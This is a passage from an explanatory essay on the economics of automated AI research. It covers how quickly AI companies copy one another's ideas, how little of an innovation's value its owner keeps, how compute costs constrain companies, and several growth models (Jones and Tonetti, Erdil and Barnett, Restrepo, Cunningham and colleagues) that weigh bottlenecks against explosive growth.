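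The loss would be smaller than in the model, where the leader's profits vanish as soon as a rival overtakes it. Many customers stay out of habit, or because changing suppliers is expensive. Automated research would also lower the cost of making discoveries. A company would get a higher return on its research spending if its discoveries earned a seventh as much as before but cost a hundredth as much to make.

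Companies could still profit from things their competitors can't rent, such as a trusted brand, a factory, private data or many existing customers. An AI company could also keep its best automated researchers for itself and rent out only weaker ones. The assumption that every company has equally good researchers would then be false, and the AI company might keep a lead for years.

### How fast AI companies learn from each other

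AI companies already find it hard to keep an idea to themselves. Several companies, including DeepSeek, released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. In *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Epoch AI also mentions a rumour that Anthropic had built its own version in about two weeks.

Google DeepMind revealed only the general design of AlphaFold 2 when it first announced the system. Within seven months, a small team of academics had built a similar one. Their system scored about 80% on one measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and may have needed only half as much training compute.

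Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on Claude's answers. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens this way, 25 times as many as it took to transfer many of DeepSeek-R1's abilities to smaller models. The best of those smaller models scored 94% on a set of mathematics problems, close to R1's 97%, but only 62% on difficult science questions, compared with R1's 72%. So copying can transfer some abilities much better than others.

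A company that copies an idea still has to train a new model, which might take three months, and the leader can use that time to improve further. Epoch AI points out that companies with the most compute also get ideas by reading everyone else's papers. It cites a study that found a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when similar firms spend 10% more on research.

### What the owner loses and what society loses

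An inventor can earn very little from an invention that does a great deal of good. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. They kept about 7% at first, and their share then shrank by roughly 20% a year as competitors caught up. Most of the rest went to consumers through lower prices.

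This figure is an average for nearly the whole American economy, based on how profits and prices moved when productivity rose. It includes improvements that nobody tried to own, and companies with strong patents can keep a much larger share. It can't be used to predict what an AI company would keep, but it shows that a small share is normal even when human researchers make the discoveries.

The owner's loss is not in itself a loss to society. Suppose an idea cuts the cost of a service by 1%, and customers spend $50 billion a year on that service. If the owner keeps the idea secret and leaves its price unchanged, it gains $500 million a year and its customers gain nothing. If every competitor copies the idea at once, the price falls by 1% and the customers gain the $500 million instead. Society may even gain more, because the lower price will attract new customers.

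Society does lose when companies skip research because they expect to be copied. If a company captures 2.2% of an idea's value, which is Nordhaus's average, the idea has to be worth about 45 times its cost to pay for itself. A project that costs $10 million and would benefit the public by $300 million would bring the company only $6.6 million, so a company that cared only about profit would not start it. If automated researchers cut the cost to $1 million, the project would become profitable at the same share.

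Cheap research could therefore make up for weak ownership of discoveries, at least where most of the cost was thinking. It would help less with drug trials, which would still be expensive and whose results competitors could read. That is one reason governments grant patents on drugs and pay for some trials.

Competition can also cause too much research of one kind. Ten companies might each spend compute on the same discovery, hoping to reach it a month before the others. Each may be acting sensibly, because the winner takes the others' customers, but the public gets the discovery only a little sooner and pays for it ten times.

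### Customers pay for experiments

Compute for experiments costs money, and a company with few customers has less to spend on it. Anthropic, for example, made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026. In the third quarter, it had $17.0 billion in revenue but bought $5 billion of short-term compute and made an operating loss of $567 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Its revenue growth also slowed, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*.

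At that rate of sales, a 1% improvement in Anthropic's products that raised revenue by 1% would bring in almost $680 million a year. A small AI company could rent the same automated researchers and have the same idea, but it would earn only a tiny fraction of that to spend on its next experiments.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on purchases and leases, excluding a further $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments. The $895.4 billion alone equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company does not have to pay it all at once, but it can't pay it out of sales unless sales grow a great deal.

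A sudden loss of customers could at first leave the company with more chips for research. It would run short only later, when it had to pay for those chips or buy the next generation. If it then had to halve its research compute, the Gemini researcher's guess implies that research would slow by almost 40%.

Competition can cause the same problem even if a company keeps all its customers. In Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, an analyst expects Anthropic's revenue to keep growing if use of Claude rises faster than the price of each token falls. If the price halves, for example, use has to more than double for revenue to grow. A discovery that every AI company copies could lower prices that much. Customers would benefit, but unless they used much more AI, the companies would have less money for experiments.

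This limit is hardest on small companies. At $2 per chip per hour, a company that spent its entire $5 million in sales on compute could run about 285 chips for a year. That is enough for hundreds of experiments the size of those in InnovationEval, which allowed 3,000 chip-hours each, but far too little for the final training run of GPT-4.5, which cost at least $130 million by the estimates in an earlier section. The company could still sell a good idea to a larger one if it could prove that the idea worked without revealing it.

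Investors can pay for experiments before customers do. According to figures that capefearadvisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion covered less than 40% of its $34 billion in costs, and close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. A company with promising automated researchers and no customers could also raise money from investors, but only from those who believe it will eventually have something to sell.

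## What the bottlenecks mean for economic growth

A discovery adds to economic growth only when people use it to produce more, and most production is not research. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will therefore create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs. They disagree with the heads of leading AI companies, including Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who expect scientific discovery to matter most.

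### Research or ordinary work

US output per hour worked grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. Total factor productivity, which excludes growth from giving workers more capital (such as machines and buildings), grew by about 0.8% a year. Erdil and Barnett attribute half of that 0.8% to research, split evenly between private and public. Research therefore produced about a fifth of the growth in output per hour. About half came from additional capital, and much of the rest from better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing methods.

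One estimate is that 1% more labour raises American output by about 0.6%, roughly five times as much as 1% more research does. At those rates, doubling the country's effective labour would raise output by about 50%, and doubling its research by about 9%. Crediting research with all growth in total factor productivity would increase the 9% to 23%.

The estimate that research accounts for a fifth of the growth is probably too low, because better technology also makes it worth buying more machines. In the standard growth model, each 1% rise in total factor productivity eventually raises output per worker by about 1.7%. Research would then account for about 35% of the growth, though ordinary labour would still matter more.

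Erdil and Barnett accept that fully automating research, and nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. But they expect a shortage of compute to end a software-driven acceleration early. They add that software and laboratory equipment have already automated large parts of research without causing an explosion.

Erdil and Barnett also think AI will be able to do most other jobs before it can do all of a researcher's. An American government survey lists 14 tasks for medical scientists, and they judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for only six. It was enough for just one of the five most important tasks, which include handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples.

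Critics dispute several of these premises, and some question the order of automation, at least for AI research. AI researchers are so well paid that replacing them could be worthwhile even if the AI systems were expensive to run. Mistakes also matter less in research than in surgery, since one excellent idea can make up for many bad ones. And few laws require research to be done by a person.

The evidence so far supports the critics on this point. OpenAI's agents already finish almost half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff give them. But Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey in which nine in ten of more than 5,000 executives reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years. However, Erdil and Barnett's prediction was about full automation, and people at OpenAI still choose what to research.

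Other critics reject the historical evidence because earlier tools left people in charge, with their limited memory, short working days and long training. A fully automated researcher would have none of these limits. This is a good reason not to extrapolate from past automation, but automated researchers would still need experiments. Critics also question whether compute would be scarce, because AI could design better chips. Erdil and Barnett agree that AI could speed up chip production, but only if companies used it throughout the supply chain, which would itself be broad automation.

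Another objection is that value should not be measured by economic output. A cure for cancer might be worth far more to patients than it adds to output, and a lead in military research could make a country more powerful without making it much richer. One of the two authors replied that technological progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and ordinary labour, so research can be less valuable than broad automation even if progress is extremely valuable. The claim is only that automating research alone would raise output by much less than automating other work. This clarifies the argument but still measures value by output, so it does not answer the objection about cures.

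### Why output follows the slowest tasks

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled the economy as a set of complementary tasks that AI gradually automates. In their model, the tasks not yet automated can hold growth back, but growth can explode if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti later fitted a similar model to American data in *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026). They assume that the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3. In the simplest version, if one task's output stays fixed while every other task's becomes infinite, the economy produces only as much as that one task allows. For example, a builder with unlimited plans, permits and accounts can still put up only as many houses as the bricklayers can build.

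Suppose that half of all spending goes on thinking tasks and half on physical ones, and AI makes the thinking tasks free and unlimited. If tasks with a share s of spending become free and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

When s is one half and σ is 0.3, better thinking can raise output by at most 35%. The table gives the maximum increase for other values of s and σ.

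| Tasks that become free | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of spending) | 1.01 times | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| All thinking work, if it is a third of spending | 1.2 times | 1.5 times | 3.4 times |
| Half of all tasks | 1.35 times | 2 times | 8 times |
| 95% of tasks | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

These figures assume that people who used to do the free tasks do not move to the physical ones. If they did, and were equally good at them, the labour on physical tasks would double, and output in the main example would rise 2.7-fold instead of 1.35-fold. With σ at 0.5, output would rise fourfold, as in Benjamin Jones's model of research when half the budget becomes free.

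In *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer gives each person 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times as productive. He concludes that growth cannot accelerate much until machines do the vast majority of tasks.

### From a single gain to faster growth

Making a fixed set of tasks free gives output a one-time boost. Growth keeps accelerating only if machines also take over more tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost at least 87% of their later productivity growth, even if existing kinds of machines had kept improving.

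That figure is preliminary. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate when firms had automated them. They found that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people improved at theirs, but the gap falls to 0.1 points if automation happened half as fast as ChatGPT estimated. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk they gave in February 2026, attributes only around half of past growth to automation.

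In their model of the future, some of the economy's output pays for research. Research improves the machines, which take over more tasks, including research tasks, and so raise output again. Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of this feedback with a number, Φ (capital phi). If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth in income per person eventually settles at

Φn / (1−Φ),

where n is the rate of population growth. When they base the simulation on American business as a whole, Φ is 0.95. With the population growing by 1% a year, long-run growth is then 19% a year, although the economy takes more than a century to get close. A small error in Φ would change this greatly, since a value of 0.90 gives 9%. If every machine improved as fast as those in the computer industry, Φ would be 2.06. A simple calculation with that value produces infinite income after about 23 years, but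 in the full model the bottlenecks delay it to about 40.

These results assume that the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero. If 3% of tasks always need people, growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people get better at their work. That 3% might include running a kindergarten class and comforting a patient with dementia at night. Nobody knows the true share, and 3% is only an illustration.

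### Where abundant genius would go

Growth models usually include the number of researchers but not which problems they should work on. In *Genius on Demand*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) ask where an organisation should use a few geniuses, and what changes when AI provides an unlimited number.

In their model, questions lie along a line from 0 to 1, and everyone knows the answer to the question in the middle. Routine workers use that answer to guess the others, so their guesses get worse with distance and eventually become useless. A genius works out each answer from first principles. This always succeeds, but it takes more effort the further the question is from what people already know. At a distance d from the known answer, the value of each worker's answer is

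routine worker: 1 − d/q, or nothing if d is greater than q
genius: 1 − ηd²,

where q is the distance at which routine workers' guesses become useless and η (eta) measures how quickly the genius's effort grows. The table uses a q of 0.25, with an η of 2 for human geniuses and 3 for slightly less efficient AI ones.

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | AI genius | Human genius |
|---|---|---|---|
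| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If human geniuses are scarce and there is no AI, they should work on the questions where they add the most to what routine workers can do. They add 0.38 at a distance of 0.1, 0.88 at 0.25 and 0.50 at 0.5, so they should work near the point where routine workers have to give up and leave the hardest questions unanswered.

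Unlimited AI geniuses would take over those middling questions. The human geniuses would move to the hardest ones, where their advantage over AI is largest. Managers would keep the routine workers at first, but in the long run AI would replace those workers too, since its answers are worth 0.97, compared with 0.60 for theirs.

With these numbers, routine workers on their own produce a total value of 0.25, while unlimited AI geniuses produce 0.75. Once AI has answered every question, more copies add nothing. The model leaves out experiments. It also leaves out building on earlier answers, which is how research produces growth. It is therefore more useful for deciding who should do which work than for predicting how fast an economy will grow.

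Garicano (2025) writes in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* that the outcome depends on what remains scarce once AI is abundant. The scarce resource could be chips, human time or problems defined well enough to hand to an AI system. Defining a problem means specifying the job, supplying the data, checking the result and making it safe to pay for.

Suppose AI solves 80% of problems, and each solution is worth $100, so an average attempt is worth $80. If defining a problem costs $50, companies will keep creating problems until chips run short, and the owners of the chips will earn $30 per attempt. If defining a problem costs $90, nobody will create new ones. Spare chips will earn nothing, and the owners of existing problems will collect the full $80 per attempt.

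If every problem still needs a person, human time is the scarce input and the income goes to workers. Garicano's example is radiology. AI systems have beaten radiologists on some tests since 2017, but demand for radiologists is at a record high because scans vary and somebody has to take responsibility. AI research may be similar for now.

### Growth tied to compute

In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume on the economics of AI, Restrepo (2025) considers a future in which no work needs a person. He assumes that AI with enough compute can do any job, including physical work through machines.

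Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy and doing science, from supplementary work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality. Growth cannot continue for long without more bottleneck work, but supplementary work can stay the same while everything else expands. As compute grows, the economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, because relying on a fixed number of people for any of it would limit growth. People can still earn wages, but no more than it would cost to do their work with compute, so their share of income shrinks towards zero.

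Once AI does all the science too, more compute raises output both directly and through better technology. In the long run,

growth of technology = g/β
growth of output = g × (1 + 1/β),

where g is the growth rate of compute and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If 1/β is 0.3, in line with the estimate of research returns for the American economy, and compute grows by 10% a year, technology improves by 3% a year and output grows by 13%.

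Restrepo also works out how to divide compute between science and production. With the same numbers and a standard assumption about the value of extra income, a society that discounts the future by 2% a year should eventually use a fifth of its compute for science. It should use more at first if science starts out behind. This result supports Erdil and Barnett's view that most AI will do ordinary work, even though his model assumes that AI can do every research task.

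In this model, automated science raises the growth rate but does not cause an infinite explosion. This is largely because Restrepo assumes that compute grows at a steady rate, however rich the economy becomes. If the economy instead spent a fixed share of its output on chips, each doubling of compute would eventually make compute grow about 23% faster, and growth would explode. His result therefore applies if something, such as a shortage of energy, keeps compute growth steady.

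### When output pays for more chips

Cunningham and colleagues include this loop from output to compute. It works only if AI is useful outside AI research, so they distinguish narrow capability, which is skill at improving algorithms, from broad capability, which is usefulness in the wider economy. Narrow capability may grow faster because AI can easily check whether an algorithm has improved. Results are also easy to check in much of mathematics and programming, so even a narrow acceleration could have large effects in a few fields.

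Suppose a 1% improvement in algorithms speeds up their further improvement by 1.2%, so that progress in algorithms accelerates. If the same 1% also weakens the effect of algorithms on broad capability by 0.3%, the corresponding figure for broad capability is 1.2 − 0.3 = 0.9. Because this is below 1, growth in broad capability slows despite the accelerating progress in algorithms.

If broad capability does keep improving, AI progress can feed on itself in three ways:

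* Better AI improves algorithms, which make AI better still.
* Better AI raises output, which pays for more training compute and data.
* Higher output also pays for more chips to run experiments and automated researchers, which improve algorithms.

The acceleration sustains itself if the strengths of these three feedbacks add up to more than 1. In symbols, the condition is

ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) / [1 − ε(Ȧ, A)]
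+ ε(Y, C) × [ε(C, T) + ε(C, D)]
+ ε(C, A) × ε(Y, C) × [ε(Ȧ, E) + ε(Ȧ, K)] / [1 − ε(Ȧ, A)] > 1.

As before, A is algorithmic efficiency, Ȧ is its speed of improvement, C is AI capability and each ε is an elasticity. Y is output, T is training compute, D is data, E is experiment compute and K is compute for running automated researchers.

Cunningham and colleagues put the feedback in the first line at about 0.6 of the required strength, so the other two lines would have to supply the remaining 0.4. They do not estimate those two, but their other figures allow a rough calculation. If two thirds of research spending goes on compute, and the contribution of data is ignored, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to raise output by almost 4%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that rate, the economy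 would have grown by about 80% between the two models, far more than it did.

The loop is much stronger inside an AI company, where output means the company's own revenue. Cunningham and colleagues cite revenue growth of around threefold a year. The 16 points took more than a year to gain, so revenue grew by over 7% per point, well above the required 4%. A company could therefore pass the test if better models caused all of its growth and it could keep buying chips at the same price. The whole industry cannot keep buying at the same price as easily, because companies compete for the same chips. New chip factories and power stations also take years to build, so this loop eases the shortage of compute much more slowly than better algorithms could.

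### Five years and several decades

| Model | Around five years | Several decades |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti, if automation follows its past pattern | Growth stays close to 2% a year | Growth reaches 2.5% by 2075; incomes are 13% above trend in 2060 |
| Jones and Tonetti, if all machines improve like computers | Growth is about 6% in 2030 | Growth is almost 10% in 2040; income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people |
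| Erdil and Barnett | AI spreads through ordinary jobs before it fully automates research | Growth is perhaps ten times as fast as today, or more |
| Restrepo | No dated forecast | Output grows somewhat faster than compute |
| Cunningham and colleagues | AI research could accelerate well before the wider economy | Higher output pays for more compute, which could sustain the acceleration |

The dates in the faster of Jones and Tonetti's simulations are best read as showing how quickly growth could accelerate once machines everywhere improved like computers. The simulation isn't realistic enough to take literally, since it can end in infinite income and starts with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the American economy's previous rate.

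The models' forecasts differ more over several decades than over five years, but people also disagree about the near future. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) agrees with Charles Jones that bottlenecks will keep AI's effect on growth small for at least a decade or two. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, because it expects automation sooner than Jones does. It describes a version of the fast simulation in which growth reaches 13% by 2040, so Jones and Tonetti's numbers have probably changed since March. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the wider disagreement between economists and AI companies largely to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

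It may take a very long time to tell from growth statistics whether people will always be needed for some tasks. In the slower simulation, growth follows almost the same path for the next 75 years whether machines eventually take over every task or people always have to do 3% of them.
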